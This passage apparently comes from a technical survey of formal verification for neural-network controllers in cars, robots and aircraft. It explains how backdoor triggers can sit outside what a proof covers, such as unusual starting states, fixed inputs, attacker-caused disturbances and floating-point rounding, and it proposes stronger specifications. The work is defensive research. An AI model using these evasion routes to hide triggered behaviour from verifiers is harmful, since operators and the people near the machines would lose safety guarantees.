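Regulators have had much the same argument about cars. In May 2024, NHTSA issued a rule requiring automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks. Most of the rule covers braking when a crash is imminent, but two tests check for braking without cause. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover holes at roadworks. In the other, it passes between two stationary cars in the neighbouring lanes. In both tests, the system may add no more than 0.25g to any braking by the driver. Carmakers have until September 2029 to comply, but *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that litigation and a regulatory freeze have left it uncertain whether the rule will take effect, and in what form.

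ASC, one of the industry bodies that opposed the two tests, objected that a manufacturer could program a car to pass any specific test of this kind. Others argued that two scenarios are a poor measure of how often a system will brake needlessly on real roads. NHTSA agreed that the tests are "by no means comprehensive" and that it could not test every circumstance. But it did not accept this as a reason to have no tests, because some earlier sensors had trouble with steel plates and a test would stop the problem from coming back.

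NHTSA's answer is good for accidental faults, which tend to recur in known places. ASC's objection is stronger when someone is trying to evade the rule. A proof that the car never brakes needlessly would address part of that objection, since a car could not pass by behaving well in only two scenes. But the car could still cause other kinds of harm that the designer had not thought to forbid.

Added limits also need some tolerance, which a payload can use. Consumer Reports asked for no extra braking in the two tests. NHTSA kept the 0.25g limit because light braking is hard to distinguish from wind, tyre friction and engine drag, and because it thought such braking was unlikely to cause a crash.

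Some additions are hard to specify or prove. To protect the car behind, the designer has to model its position, its speed and its driver's reactions, and the network may have no sensor that faces backwards. A limit on braking has to depend on the situation, because hard braking is sometimes the only way to avoid a crash. The proof may then become too hard for the tools. No tool has yet fully proved that the spacecraft stays within its speed limit, though the craft and its network are fairly simple. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the limit's curved shape. The best result was a proof for a smaller range of starting speeds.

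Adding properties is still worthwhile. Engineers already know many of the ways a pump or generator can be wrecked, and proved limits on pressure, speed and temperature can rule out the quickest and most violent of them for every trigger the proof covers. An attacker may then be able to cause only slower or less severe harm, which gives the operator time to notice it.

The designer needs a property for every harm that matters, because the attacker needs only one harm that no property covers. A systematic search for uncovered behaviour can reduce the number of uncovered harms, but the attacker may have read the specification, since many are public, and can choose the payload after the designer has finished the list of properties.

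## Triggers outside what the proof covered

A payload has to satisfy the verified property only where the proof applies. The backdoors in the previous two sections had triggers that the proof covered, so an attacker could make a car brake needlessly but could not make it hit the car in front. If the trigger lies outside what the proof covers, the triggered network can do what the property forbids even though the proof is correct.

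A closed-loop proof covers the network inputs that can occur before the time horizon in runs that start in the initial set and meet only the permitted disturbances. The proof also relies on a model of the plant and its sensors and on an assumption about the network software's arithmetic. An attacker can choose a trigger that violates any of these conditions or assumptions.

### Starting states

The tool comparison by Sasaki and colleagues shows roughly how much a current proof covers. The table shows the width of each initial set, meaning the range of starting values for each number in the state. The last four columns give the seconds each tool took to prove the property. A dash means the comparison lists no result.

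| Problem | Widths of the initial set | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 20 and 1 (positions), 0.2 (speeds), 0 (accelerations) | 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Attitude control | 0.01 (all six) | 3 s | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | unclear |
| Unicycle | 0.05 (positions), 0.01 (heading and speed) | 10 s | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
| Quadrotor | 0.8 (six), 0 (other six) | 5 s | 33 | 3,466 | unknown | – |
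| Cart-pole | 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 10 s | 227, smaller set | unknown | – | – |
| Navigation, standard network | 0.2 (positions), 0 (heading and speed) | 6 s | 412 | 135 | not proved | – |
| Navigation, robust network | 0.2 (positions), 0 (heading and speed) | 6 s | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 33 |

In the attitude-control problem, a network applies torques to turn a rigid body, such as a satellite. Three numbers describe how fast the body is rotating and three describe its orientation. The first of them starts between −0.45 and −0.44, so a body that starts at −0.43 is outside the set. It would take 64 trillion boxes of this size to cover every combination of values between −1 and 1. The tools could presumably handle a larger box, since three of them needed only three to seven seconds for this one. (The immrax result appears as a failure in the published table and as a proof in the text.)

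The unicycle is a simplified model of a car. If its positions are in metres, it starts somewhere in a square 5 centimetres across, and its heading can vary by about half a degree.

Some of the starting ranges have zero width. The quadrotor's roll, pitch and yaw, and their rates of change, all start at exactly zero. The proof covers the tilts that occur during the flight, but not a start from sloping ground. In the aircraft problem, the tools checked four exact starting rates of descent (19.5, 22.5, 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second), so none of the results applies to an aircraft that starts at 21.

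A plant may well start from an unusual state after a repair or a power cut. The operator can block triggers of this kind by keeping the network disconnected until a person or a simple trusted controller has brought the state into the initial set. This is practical only if the set is reasonably large. Drivers won't, for example, position a car within a 5-centimetre square before switching on its controller.

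Larger sets take more computation because the tools' enclosures become too loose, and the tools then have to split the set into pieces. CROWN-Reach split the quadrotor's initial set into 1,024 pieces and took nearly an hour. JuliaReach could not prove the property for the full set, but it succeeded with a set 1% as wide in each of six dimensions, which has a trillionth of the volume.

On the cart-pole problem, where a cart moves back and forth to balance a pole, no tool proved the property for the full set. CORA proved it after its developers cut each of the set's widths to 40%, leaving 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of the volume. CROWN-Reach returned "unknown" on what appears to be the same problem under another name. The network issues a command every 0.02 seconds, or 500 per run, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the enclosures loosen with each command.

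Training can affect how hard a network is to verify more than the choice of tool does. In the navigation problem, two networks each steer a robot around an obstacle to a goal. The problem's designers trained one in the ordinary way and the other on whole sets of states, to make it robust to small differences in the state. CORA took 412 seconds on the standard network and 2.3 seconds on the robust one. CROWN-Reach had to split the initial set into 640 pieces for the standard network but only 25 for the robust one. An operator who buys a finished network cannot choose how it is trained, but can refuse one that allows a proof only for a tiny initial set.

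### The horizon

The time horizons in the comparison range from 0.4 seconds for one of the pendulums to 40 seconds for the spacecraft. Some properties also don't apply from the start. The cart-pole property requires the pole to be almost exactly upright from the eighth second to the tenth, but places no restriction on the first eight seconds.

The networks in the comparison have no memory, so they cannot count the seconds until the horizon passes. A backdoor in such a network needs a current input that reaches the trigger value only after that, such as a falling battery level or, if the network reads one, a clock. A controller with memory can count, so a proof about it has to include the memory's contents in the state.

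Proofs that use an invariant set, such as those by Teuber and colleagues, hold for unlimited time. A reachability proof can too, if it also shows that every run from the initial set X₀ is back inside X₀ at the end of the time horizon, because the same proof then applies again from there.

Proving that a set of states is invariant also covers triggers that the plant reaches only after a long time. The shop robot's backdoor, for example, switches on near its charger. A proof that spans only ten seconds of motion from the far end of the shop may not include the charger. But the robot goes there whenever its battery runs low, so any invariant set that contains its normal working states also contains the trigger states, and the verifier has to check what the network does in them.

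The drawback is that the proof has to succeed everywhere in the set, including states the plant rarely visits, whereas a reachability proof has to succeed only along the narrow band of states the plant passes through from a small initial set.

### Near collisions in honest networks

Working backwards from the accident also avoids a time horizon. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this for 45 networks that advise an unmanned aircraft to turn left or right. They divided all possible near collisions into about 1.3 million groups. For each group, they computed the states that could have led there one second earlier, then one second before that, and so on. They stopped when no earlier states remained or when they reached a state with the two aircraft out of range, about 60,000 feet apart.

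The analysis was meant to prove the system safe under favorable assumptions. It assumed that the sensors were perfect, that the aircraft followed each instruction at once, and that the other aircraft flew in a straight line. The search still found near collisions, usually in under a minute. In one of them, the aircraft was already moving away from the other's path when the network turned it back.

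Simulations were much worse at finding these cases. Bak and Tran ran them in batches of 1.5 million, the number used in an earlier evaluation of the networks. A batch averaged 17 near collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07, or one in about 21 million runs, when they started at different altitudes and converged. One near collision found by the backward search took 159 seconds to develop, about four times the longest horizon in the 2026 comparison.

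An attacker could make a deliberate trigger at least as rare.

Bak and Tran obtained a proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, a small part of the permitted range of 100 to 1,200. The proof applies to a version of the system that rounds its measurements before passing them to the network. When they tried speeds from 950 to 1,000, they found a near collision in the original system at 964, less than 4% below the lowest speed in the proof.

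### Disturbances

In the unicycle problem, a disturbance of at most 0.0001 in either direction adds to the car's acceleration. JuliaReach treats the disturbance as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover one that changes during the run. That could be a serious omission in other problems. The Zeppelin from the section on verified properties was in danger only after particular sequences of gusts, which a proof for constant wind would not have covered.

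The cruise-control proof covers only runs in which the car in front brakes with a command of −2 for the whole 5 seconds, which slows it to about 23. If it braked at −6, its speed would be about 5 by then, and the network in the car behind could receive relative speeds that never occur in the covered runs. A backdoor could use those speeds as its trigger, and anyone driving in front could then set it off.

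Engineers usually base a disturbance bound on what is likely in nature or normal traffic, which is a poor guide when an attacker can cause the disturbance. They can widen the bound, but the property may then be false even for a network without a backdoor. For instance, if the wider bound lets the front car brake much harder, the following car may be unable to keep the required gap.

### Inputs held constant

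The proof holds two of the cruise-control network's five inputs constant. The driver's set speed is always 30, and the desired time gap is always 1.4 seconds. Drivers can change both in a real car. A backdoor that switched on at a set speed of 35 would be outside the proof for every starting state and horizon, because the set speed is 30 in every run the proof covers.

This is an easy limit to overlook, because the table of initial sets gives no hint of it. The set speed and time gap belong to the network's inputs but not to the plant's state. One remedy is to add them to the state as quantities that never change. If p stands for the settings and P for all the values that a driver can choose, the model becomes

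x' = f(x, u), p' = 0, with p(0) anywhere in P.

The proof then covers every setting in P at once, although each added quantity makes the verifier's work harder.

If there are only a few settings, the operator can repeat the proof for each. Fifty set speeds and four time gaps make 200 combinations. CORA took 3.2 seconds to check the published combination, so it could check all 200 in about eleven minutes if the others were equally easy. The car's software would also have to reject any value between the permitted settings, because a tampered value could carry the trigger.

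Other proofs also fix some inputs. Bak and Tran describe an earlier proof for HorizontalCAS, the system that advises pilots to turn, that fixed one aircraft's speed at 200 feet per second and the other's at 185. The aircraft problem in the 2026 comparison has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and every run starts with the previous advisory set to "clear of conflict". If an advisory never comes up during the ten verified seconds, the proof does not cover the network for that advisory.

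The shop robot's destination is a fixed input of the same sort. The robot's controller reads its own position and heading along with the coordinates of its destination. Younesi and colleagues note that a trigger can combine these inputs, requiring both a particular position and a particular destination. An operator who verified the robot only for trips between shelves would not have covered trips to the charger, even where both routes cross the same piece of floor.

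### Backdoored controllers in simulation

Younesi and colleagues first trained a network with no backdoor to imitate a simple formula for driving the robot. Along a test route, the network's accumulated tracking error was 57.8, compared with 54.8 for the formula. They then added a second, smaller network that multiplies the speed of both wheels. The multiplier should be 1 everywhere except in the 20-centimetre square around the charger, where it should be 10 in one version of the attack and 0 in the other.

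On a scale where 1 is the full difference between normal and triggered behaviour, the multiplier in the speed-up version strayed from its normal value by an average of 0.925 inside the square and 0.034 outside it. In the stopping version, the averages were 0.901 inside and 0.011 outside, and the robot came to rest about 9 centimetres from the charger.

The figure of 0.034 is less impressive than it looks because the full difference is 9, so the multiplier was off by about 0.3 on average when it should have been 1. Much of this error probably comes from just outside the square, since a network cannot jump from 1 to 10 at a sharp edge. As built, the backdoor would also show up in any test that included a trip to the charger. A trigger that also required an unusual heading or destination would be harder to find.

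*PNAct* puts backdoors into controllers that are supposed to obey a safety limit. Simulated robots had to reach a goal while avoiding eight hazardous areas. Entering one added to the robot's total penalty, which was not supposed to average more than 25 per attempt. The arena also held five vases, normally placed at random, and the trigger was one particular arrangement of them.

The experiments covered 45 combinations of robot, training method and frequency of triggered attempts during training. *PNAct* counts a backdoor as effective if the trigger raises the average cost and takes it above the limit. It counts the backdoor as stealthy if the cost without the trigger stays within the limit and the robot does its task at least as well with the trigger as without. By these tests, 40 of the 45 backdoors were effective and stealthy.

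In one case, the backdoored robot's average cost was 22.9 without the trigger, an arrangement of vases, and 55.2 with it. A robot trained by the same safety method but without a backdoor averaged 28.2 under normal conditions, slightly over the limit. A buyer who compared the two on test results would have chosen the one with the backdoor. The same arrangement of vases raised the other robot's cost only to 31.4, so it was not dangerous in itself.

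The limit in *PNAct* applies to an average, and no one proved that the robots respected it. Even a proof would not have helped much. If a fraction p of attempts contains the trigger, the average cost in this case is

22.9 + (55.2 − 22.9)p,

which stays below 25 as long as p is under 6.5%. The backdoor could therefore go off in about one attempt in sixteen without breaking the limit. Reachability proofs are stronger in this respect because they have to hold for every run.

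No published study appears to have run a closed-loop verifier on a backdoored controller. The experiment looks feasible, because the robot's two networks together have fewer than a thousand neurons, about as many as the largest in the 2026 comparison. The speed-up version should fail verification against a speed limit that covers the charger, but it would be useful to know how often current tools would return "unknown" instead.

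### The plant model and the sensors

A proof about a model applies to the real plant only if the two behave alike. In 2023, Cyranka, Church and Lessard showed in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* that even a small difference can matter. They studied controllers that swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. One was a short formula from earlier research, which brought the pendulum upright from all 100 starting positions in a plotted test using the kind of simulator it was trained in.

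The simulator advanced in steps of 0.05 seconds. When Cyranka and colleagues halved the step, or kept it and changed the method for computing each step, the pendulum never settled in some runs and kept repeating the same movement. They used computer-assisted proofs to show that such endless runs exist in the simulated system and are not the result of rounding errors. With the changed method, the formula's average score fell from −150 to −703, where 0 is perfect.

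The large neural network they trained on the same task held up well, with scores of −149 and −138. The large network trained to swing up a pole on a cart was less reliable. When they searched for its worst runs, the lowest total score over 2,000 steps was about 227 in the original simulator and about −396,000 after they halved the time step and changed the numerical method. They could not prove the −396,000 figure because the error bounds grew too quickly in such a large network. They did prove that some of this network's runs never fully settle even at the original step size, though the remaining wobble is small.

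These controllers had no backdoor either, but their behaviour shows why an operator should want a proof that allows for some error in the model. If a vehicle's mass is uncertain, the designer can treat it like the driver's settings, as a constant that may lie anywhere in a range. The proof then covers a trigger that depends on a heavier load, as long as the loaded vehicle's mass is within that range.

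Most closed-loop models also assume that the network receives the true state. A faulty or tampered sensor can produce a combination of readings that no real state would, and these models leave that combination out. Rathbun and colleagues used a trigger of this kind to drive their robot into another vehicle.

To cover sensor errors, the designer can let the network read x + e instead of x, where e is any error in a set E of small errors. The proof then holds for every error in E, including one that an attacker chooses. It cannot hold for every possible reading, because a network that receives only false measurements cannot keep the plant safe. The remaining protection is ordinary software that rejects impossible readings before they reach the network, and the proof has to include that software's behaviour.

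### The software that runs

A verifier analyses a mathematical function, but operators run a program on a particular processor. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that tools usually verify an exported copy of the network in a standard file format. Most research assumes that a guarantee about the copy also holds for the original. Many tools also treat the network's numbers as real numbers with unlimited precision, while the running program rounds after almost every operation.

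Rounding makes the order of addition matter. The common double-precision format can store every whole number up to 2⁵³, which is about 9 quadrillion, but immediately above that it can store only even numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give this example:

- (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, because the computer rounds 2⁵³ + 1 down to 2⁵³;
- (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1, because nothing needs rounding.

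In real arithmetic, both sums are 1.

Each neuron adds up many numbers, and the file that describes the network does not fix the order, which may depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the program handles at once. Cordeiro and colleagues add that some programs choose between several methods of calculation as they run, or merge layers of the network to save time. The same file can therefore give slightly different commands on two machines or, on parallel hardware, on two runs of the same machine.

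A verifier can thus be sound for the real-number network and unsound for the network as deployed. The differences between the two are usually tiny in networks that nobody has tampered with, and a controller that satisfies its property by a wide margin will normally still satisfy it when deployed. However, Szász and colleagues showed that an attacker can use these differences to hide a backdoor from verifiers.

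The most direct remedy is to verify the arithmetic that the deployed program performs. The operator fixes the processor, the library and the order of operations, and the verifier computes its bounds with the same order, precision and rounding. Szász and colleagues show that standard methods for bounding a network's output are then sound for the deployed network too. This requires the program to perform the same operations in the same order every time. They know of no verifier that is sound when the order can vary unpredictably.

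Software verifiers are another option, since they analyse the program's code and not an idealised network. But they often fail to reach a conclusion on programs as large as most neural networks, as they did in the study of eight such tools.

The designer can also avoid the problem by using fixed-point numbers, which keep a set number of digits after the point. A processor stores them as integers, and integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as no total becomes too large to store. Researchers have built verifiers for networks that use integers. Converting a network to integers changes its behaviour slightly, so the operator has to verify the converted version.

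For small controllers, the verifier can also use the rounding in Bak and Tran's proof. If the deployed system rounds its measurements to a grid before the network reads them, the network can receive only a finite number of inputs. The verifier can run the network on each one and record the command, using the deployed software if necessary. A trigger that falls between grid points never reaches the network, and the check includes any trigger that falls on one. The proof does not apply if the aircraft flies without the rounding step.

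Finally, the operator must ensure that the verified file is the one that runs. A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from every bit of a file, and in practice nobody can alter the file without changing the hash. The operator can record the hash when the proof is complete and have the machine check the file against it at each startup.

Checking the hash of the network file is not enough. Younesi and colleagues describe an attacker who leaves the original controller untouched and uses a software update to add the second network beside it. The original file would still match its hash, and the proof about it would still be correct, while the robot's wheels received ten times the verified speed. Both the proof and the hash have to cover everything that can change a measurement before it reaches the network or a command before it reaches the motors.

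## Specifications that compare a controller with a reference or with itself

A proof can cover every input and all the software between the sensors and the motors, yet fail to rule out any payload that the proven property permits. Designers who forbid harms one at a time always risk missing one. They might do better to specify a property that excludes triggered behaviour without naming the harm. For example, they could require the controller to behave much like a trusted one, to respond gradually to changes in its inputs, to ignore inputs that should not affect it, or to perform almost as well as possible from every state.

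The valve from the earlier sections is simple enough to illustrate each idea. If its distance from the target is x millimetres, its distance after the next step is x⁺ = x + u, where u is the controller's command. The normal controller sends u = −0.5x, which halves the distance at every step.

### Closeness to a trusted controller

Let r be a reference controller, which the operator already trusts, and k the learned one. The property is

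|k(x) − r(x)| ≤ e for every x.

The tolerance e may depend on x. Suppose r(x) = −0.5x and the tolerance is 0.4|x|. For positive x, k may then send any command from −0.9x to −0.1x, which leaves the valve between 0.1x and 0.9x. The valve always moves toward the target without crossing it, so from 5 millimetres the motor travels 5 millimetres in total, whatever a trigger does. This rules out the payload that made the motor travel 95 millimetres.

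A trigger can still slow the valve. Normally, the valve takes 4 steps to close at least 90% of its starting distance. If the triggered controller always sends −0.1x, it takes 22 steps.

A fixed tolerance works badly near the target. With e = 0.1 millimetres, a triggered controller can swing the valve between 0.067 and −0.067 millimetres forever. From either position, the reference would move the valve by 0.033 millimetres and the triggered controller moves it by 0.133. The difference is 0.1 millimetres, so every command is within the tolerance. But at one step per second, the motor travels about 11.5 metres a day.

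Closeness limits each command separately, which amounts to a safety envelope centred on r(x). The switching argument therefore applies. A trigger can select between any two controllers inside the envelope, and their commands can differ by up to 2e. The property limits the size of a payload but does not exclude one unless e is zero. If e is zero, k matches r exactly, so if r is a network with a backdoor, k has the same backdoor.

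### Why anyone trains a copy

The usual reason to train a network to imitate a trusted controller is speed. In model predictive control, a computer uses a model of the plant to find the best sequence of commands for the next several steps, sends only the first, and repeats the calculation at the next step. A small processor may not finish each calculation in time. As Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) explain in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, engineers can work out the answers in advance for some plants, but the number of separate cases can grow exponentially with the number of constraints. A network does the same amount of computation for every state.

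Engineers also make this comparison when they compress a network. They often prune it, removing some of its connections to make it smaller and faster, and then want to know whether it still behaves like the original. An operator could use the same check on software updates, using the already verified version as the reference. If an update added a payload larger than e, it would fail the check.

According to *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), a controller that closely copies its reference is not generally guaranteed to keep the plant stable or within its limits in closed loop. If the reference runs the plant right at a limit, the slightest error in the wrong direction pushes the plant past it.

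Alsmeier and colleagues avoid this by leaving room for the error when they design the reference. They treat the difference between the two controllers as a disturbance. If the commands differ by at most e, the next state differs by at most L_u·e, where L_u measures how strongly the command affects the plant. These differences can build up. After n steps, the plant may be as far as

L_u·e·(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

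from where the model predicted, where L is the most by which the plant can magnify a difference between two states in one step. The reference plans to stay at least this far inside the limits. With L = 1.1, L_u = 1 and e = 0.01, the margin is 0.16 after 10 steps but 11.6 after 50, so the method suits short plans. Under some further conditions, Alsmeier and colleagues prove that every controller within e of the reference keeps the plant inside its limits and brings it close to the target.

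"Every" again includes controllers with backdoors, but here the payload can do no more than a disturbance of that size. The exact value of e is therefore important. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) derives a similar limit on the error and notes that an error just above it could stop the plant from settling, but only if it occurred at the most harmful place. The paper describes this as unlikely in practice, but an attacker would choose that place deliberately.

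How engineers check the tolerance matters for the same reason. Some earlier methods that Alsmeier and colleagues describe compare the two controllers at randomly chosen states and use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical result, to generalize to the rest. If a million random states all pass, the inequality gives 99% confidence that the tolerance fails at no more than about 0.15% of states. This may be good enough for accidental errors, but a trigger can easily occupy a smaller region. *SimCert* (2026), a method for compressed networks, also gives probabilistic certificates. To exclude a large payload, the bound has to hold at every state.

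### Proving that two networks are equivalent

If the reference is also a network, tools can directly prove that its outputs are close to the controller's. Bounding each network separately works poorly. If both can output anything from 0 to 10 over some set of inputs, the separate bounds allow a difference of 10, even if the networks are identical. *NeuroDiff* (2020) therefore also bounds the difference between each neuron and its counterpart in the other network, one layer at a time. The difference starts at zero, because both networks receive the same input, and it grows slowly if their weights are similar.

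Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) developed this approach further in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, with a tool called VeryDiff. They tested it on aircraft collision-avoidance networks and pruned copies of them. VeryDiff proved 150 pairs of networks equivalent within a set tolerance and found counterexamples for 153. α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier, proved 121 pairs equivalent and found counterexamples for 150. On problems that both tools solved, VeryDiff was typically about 15 times faster.

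The advantage may shrink as the weights of the two networks diverge. If an attacker retrains a network heavily to insert a backdoor, the tool may therefore return "unknown" instead of a counterexample. The operator can reject the copy for that reason alone, since an honest supplier could prune the network more gently.

For networks that choose among a few options, such as advice to a pilot, the property is instead that the network and its reference choose the same option for every input. Teuber, Kern and colleagues consider this typically impossible to prove over large input regions, because pruning always changes some choices. They propose requiring agreement only where the reference is confident, meaning it scores its preferred option at least δ on a scale from 0 to 1. VeryDiff proved 77 such properties for networks that classify particle collisions at CERN, and α,β-CROWN proved 18.

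This does not constrain the copy where the reference has low confidence, so an attacker can put the trigger there. For three of the CERN networks, both tools could prove agreement only where the reference's confidence was at least 99.99999%. Teuber, Kern and colleagues call this an extremely limited guarantee.

### A limit on how fast the command can change

Many operators have no trusted controller to compare with. They can instead compare the learned controller's commands for different inputs. A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the command may change as the input changes:

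|k(x) − k(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all x and y.

Suppose that L is 2 for the valve's controller and that a backdoor makes it send −9.5 at x = 5, where it should send −2.5. If the controller reads only the position, the bound means that it must also send wrong commands at neighbouring positions. The nearest position above 5 where it can send the normal command is 7.8. That command is −3.9, which differs from −9.5 by 5.6, or exactly 2 × 2.8. The nearest such position below 5 is 0.33. The backdoor would therefore change the commands everywhere between 0.33 and 7.8 millimetres, and almost any test would reveal it.

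The attacker has more freedom if the controller also reads a second input z, such as the water temperature in degrees. With the valve at 5 millimetres, the command has to change by 7 millimetres between a normal temperature and the trigger temperature, so the two must be at least 3.5 degrees apart. If the valve position can differ too, the triggered state must still be at least 2.8 units from any normally treated state. But if the water is normally below 40 degrees and the trigger is 60, the bound lets the command change by 40 millimetres, far more than the backdoor needs, so a backdoor with a distant trigger can satisfy the bound.

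The choice of units can make the bound meaningless. Suppose that z is a pressure and the trigger raises it by 0.01 bar, which is 1,000 pascals. With L = 2, the command may change by 0.02 millimetres if the network reads the pressure in bar and by 2,000 millimetres if it reads it in pascals. Rescaling the inputs helps only if somebody decides how much each one ought to matter. It is clearer to give each input its own bound:

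|k(x, z) − k(x′, z′)| ≤ L_x|x − x′| + L_z|z − z′|.

The bounds can't be very tight for inputs that matter, because a car may have to go from cruising to full braking as the gap shrinks by a few metres. A bound loose enough to allow that also allows a payload to take effect just as quickly.

A Lipschitz bound becomes much stronger if the operator also knows what the controller does at a grid of points. This is how Alsmeier and colleagues certify their copies for every state. Let L_r and L_k be the bounds for the reference and the network, and suppose that the two agree to within h at each grid point. If every state is within a distance d of a grid point, the two controllers differ by at most

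h + (L_r + L_k)d

anywhere. A trigger then has nowhere distant to hide. For the valve, with L_r = 0.5, L_k = 2 and perfect agreement on the grid, a tolerance of 0.1 millimetres requires d = 0.04. Covering positions from −5 to 5 takes 125 grid points. A controller with six inputs of the same range would need 125⁶, or about 3.8 trillion.

Tools can prove bounds of this kind for some networks. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a related property, global robustness, which requires that whenever two inputs in a given region differ by at most ε, their outputs differ by at most δ. Most earlier verifiers prove only local robustness, which compares one chosen input with its neighbours, so the check does not cover a trigger far from the chosen inputs. Global robustness covers every pair of inputs in the region. However, two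 inputs that are 10ε apart are connected by a chain of intermediate inputs, each at most ε from the next, so their outputs can differ by up to 10δ. Like a Lipschitz bound, global robustness therefore still allows a distant trigger to change the command a great deal.

The tool, SABRE, analyses two copies of the network together and bounds the difference between corresponding neurons. When a bound is too loose, it treats positive and negative differences as separate cases. Fukuda and colleagues tried it on 230 problems about aircraft collision-avoidance networks, allowing seven minutes for each. An older method without this splitting solved 42, and SABRE solved another 67. The other 121 remained undecided, although these networks have only about 300 neurons.

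### Inputs that should not matter

Setting L_z to zero in the bound above gives a stricter property:

k(x, z) = k(x, z′) for all x, z and z′.

The controller must send the same command for every value of z. If it does, no trigger carried by z can have any effect, whether the trigger is near or distant and whether or not its payload would be harmful.

Computer security has had a version of this idea since 1982, when Goguen and Meseguer defined noninterference for a computer with several users who issue commands and observe results. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) restates their definition. One group of users does not interfere with another if deleting all of the first group's commands from the history never changes what the second group observes. For a controller, the first group would be whoever can influence z, and the observation would be the command to the plant.

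*Hypercontracts* (2021) explains that no property of single runs can express noninterference. In the valve example, suppose there were a set P that contained all of a controller's runs exactly when the controller ignored z. Controller A always halves the distance, and controller B always overshoots by sending −1.9x. Neither uses z, so P must contain all their runs, at every value of z. A backdoored controller could act like A when z is 0 and like B when z is 1, with z constant throughout each run. Each of its runs is also a run of A or of B, so P contains them all even though the controller depends on z, which contradicts the definition of P.

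To catch it, a verifier has to compare two runs that differ only in z. Clarkson and Schneider coined the term hyperproperty for requirements on the whole set of runs a system can produce. Noninterference is one of the hyperproperties that two runs are enough to disprove.

Disconnecting an input is often the simplest way to make a controller ignore it. Proving independence is more useful for an input that matters only some of the time. For example, a cruise-control network needs the driver's set speed on an open road but should ignore it when the car is too close to the one in front. The designer can require k(x, z) = k(x, z′) only for states x with a short gap. A trained network will rarely satisfy an exact equality, so the designer would have to allow a small difference, which a payload can use.

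If the controller has memory, the property has to compare whole sequences of commands. A single-step comparison would miss a network that stores z at one step, sends the normal command, and acts on the stored value later.

A backdoor still passes if its trigger is in an input that the controller legitimately needs. The shop robot's backdoor depended on the robot's position, which the robot needed to steer.

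Another property that compares pairs of inputs can restrict some of these triggers. Monotonicity requires the output to change in only one direction as an input rises. For cruise control, it could say that a larger gap never leads to harder braking:

k(g, s) ≤ k(g′, s) whenever g ≤ g′,

where k is the acceleration, g the gap and s all the other inputs. If a backdoored network braked hard at a gap of 90, it would then have to brake at least as hard at every shorter gap with the same speeds, and the fault would show up on an ordinary test drive. The attacker would have to use one of the other inputs. But the designer may have to train the network specially to satisfy the property.

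Until recently, VNN-LIB, the standard language for giving problems to verifiers, made such properties awkward to write. Version 1.0 could describe only one network with one input and one output. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that users who wanted to compare two runs had to merge two copies into one large network, so the file they verified was not the file they deployed. The new version lets users declare a second network that is identical to the first or has the same structure but different weights. Verifiers can then reuse results from one copy when they analyse the other, which Roy and colleagues expect to save a great deal of work.

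The 2026 competition described by Ladner and colleagues adopted the new format widely. It also included monotonicity properties for networks that run databases and stream video, in a group of 194 problems, all of which α,β-CROWN solved. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) shows how to check other comparisons with existing verifiers by attaching small hand-built networks that encode the condition. Its examples include Lipschitz bounds and "dependency fairness", which requires that certain inputs do not affect a decision.

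### Near-optimal performance from every state

Instead of saying which inputs may matter, the designer can state what the controller is for. Let c(x, u) be the cost of sending command u in state x. Let J_k(x) be the total cost when controller k starts from x, and J\*(x) the lowest total that any controller could achieve. A performance property could require

J_k(x) ≤ 1.1·J\*(x) for every x,

so that no trigger makes the total cost more than 10% higher than necessary.

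For the valve, let c(x, u) = x² + 2u², which penalises both distance from the target and large movements of the motor. The normal controller, u = −0.5x, minimises the total cost, which is J\*(x) = 2x², or 50 when the valve starts 5 millimetres from the target. The total costs are about 1,080 for the overshooting payload and 134 for the slow one, so the limit of 55 excludes both.

To prove the property, a verifier can look for a function V that falls by at least the cost of each step:

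V(x) − V(x + k(x)) ≥ c(x, k(x)).

This is a stronger form of the Lyapunov condition. Summing it over a run shows that the total cost is at most V at the starting state. With V(x) = 2.2x², which is 1.1 times the lowest cost, the condition permits any command from −(5/7)x to −(1/3)x when x is positive. The table shows the worst that a trigger can do under each condition when the valve starts at 5 millimetres. In normal operation, the valve travels 5 millimetres and takes 4 steps.

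| Condition proved for every state | Most motor travel | Most steps to get within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% closer at each step | 95 mm | 22 |
| Command within 0.4\|x\| of the reference | 5 mm | 22 |
| V = 2.2x² falls by at least the cost of each step | 5 mm | 6 |

The performance condition restricts a backdoor the most here, and it doesn't require a list of payloads in advance. It works because most ways of misusing the motor also waste time or movement, and the cost function includes both.

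This might work on a larger problem with Julian and Kochenderfer's scoring table, which penalises needless alerts as well as near collisions. Someone could try to prove that their networks' advice never scores much worse than the best available option. A network with a backdoor that sent the pilot on a pointless climb would probably fail this check. Harmless disagreements with the table would pass, because they mostly involve options with nearly equal scores.

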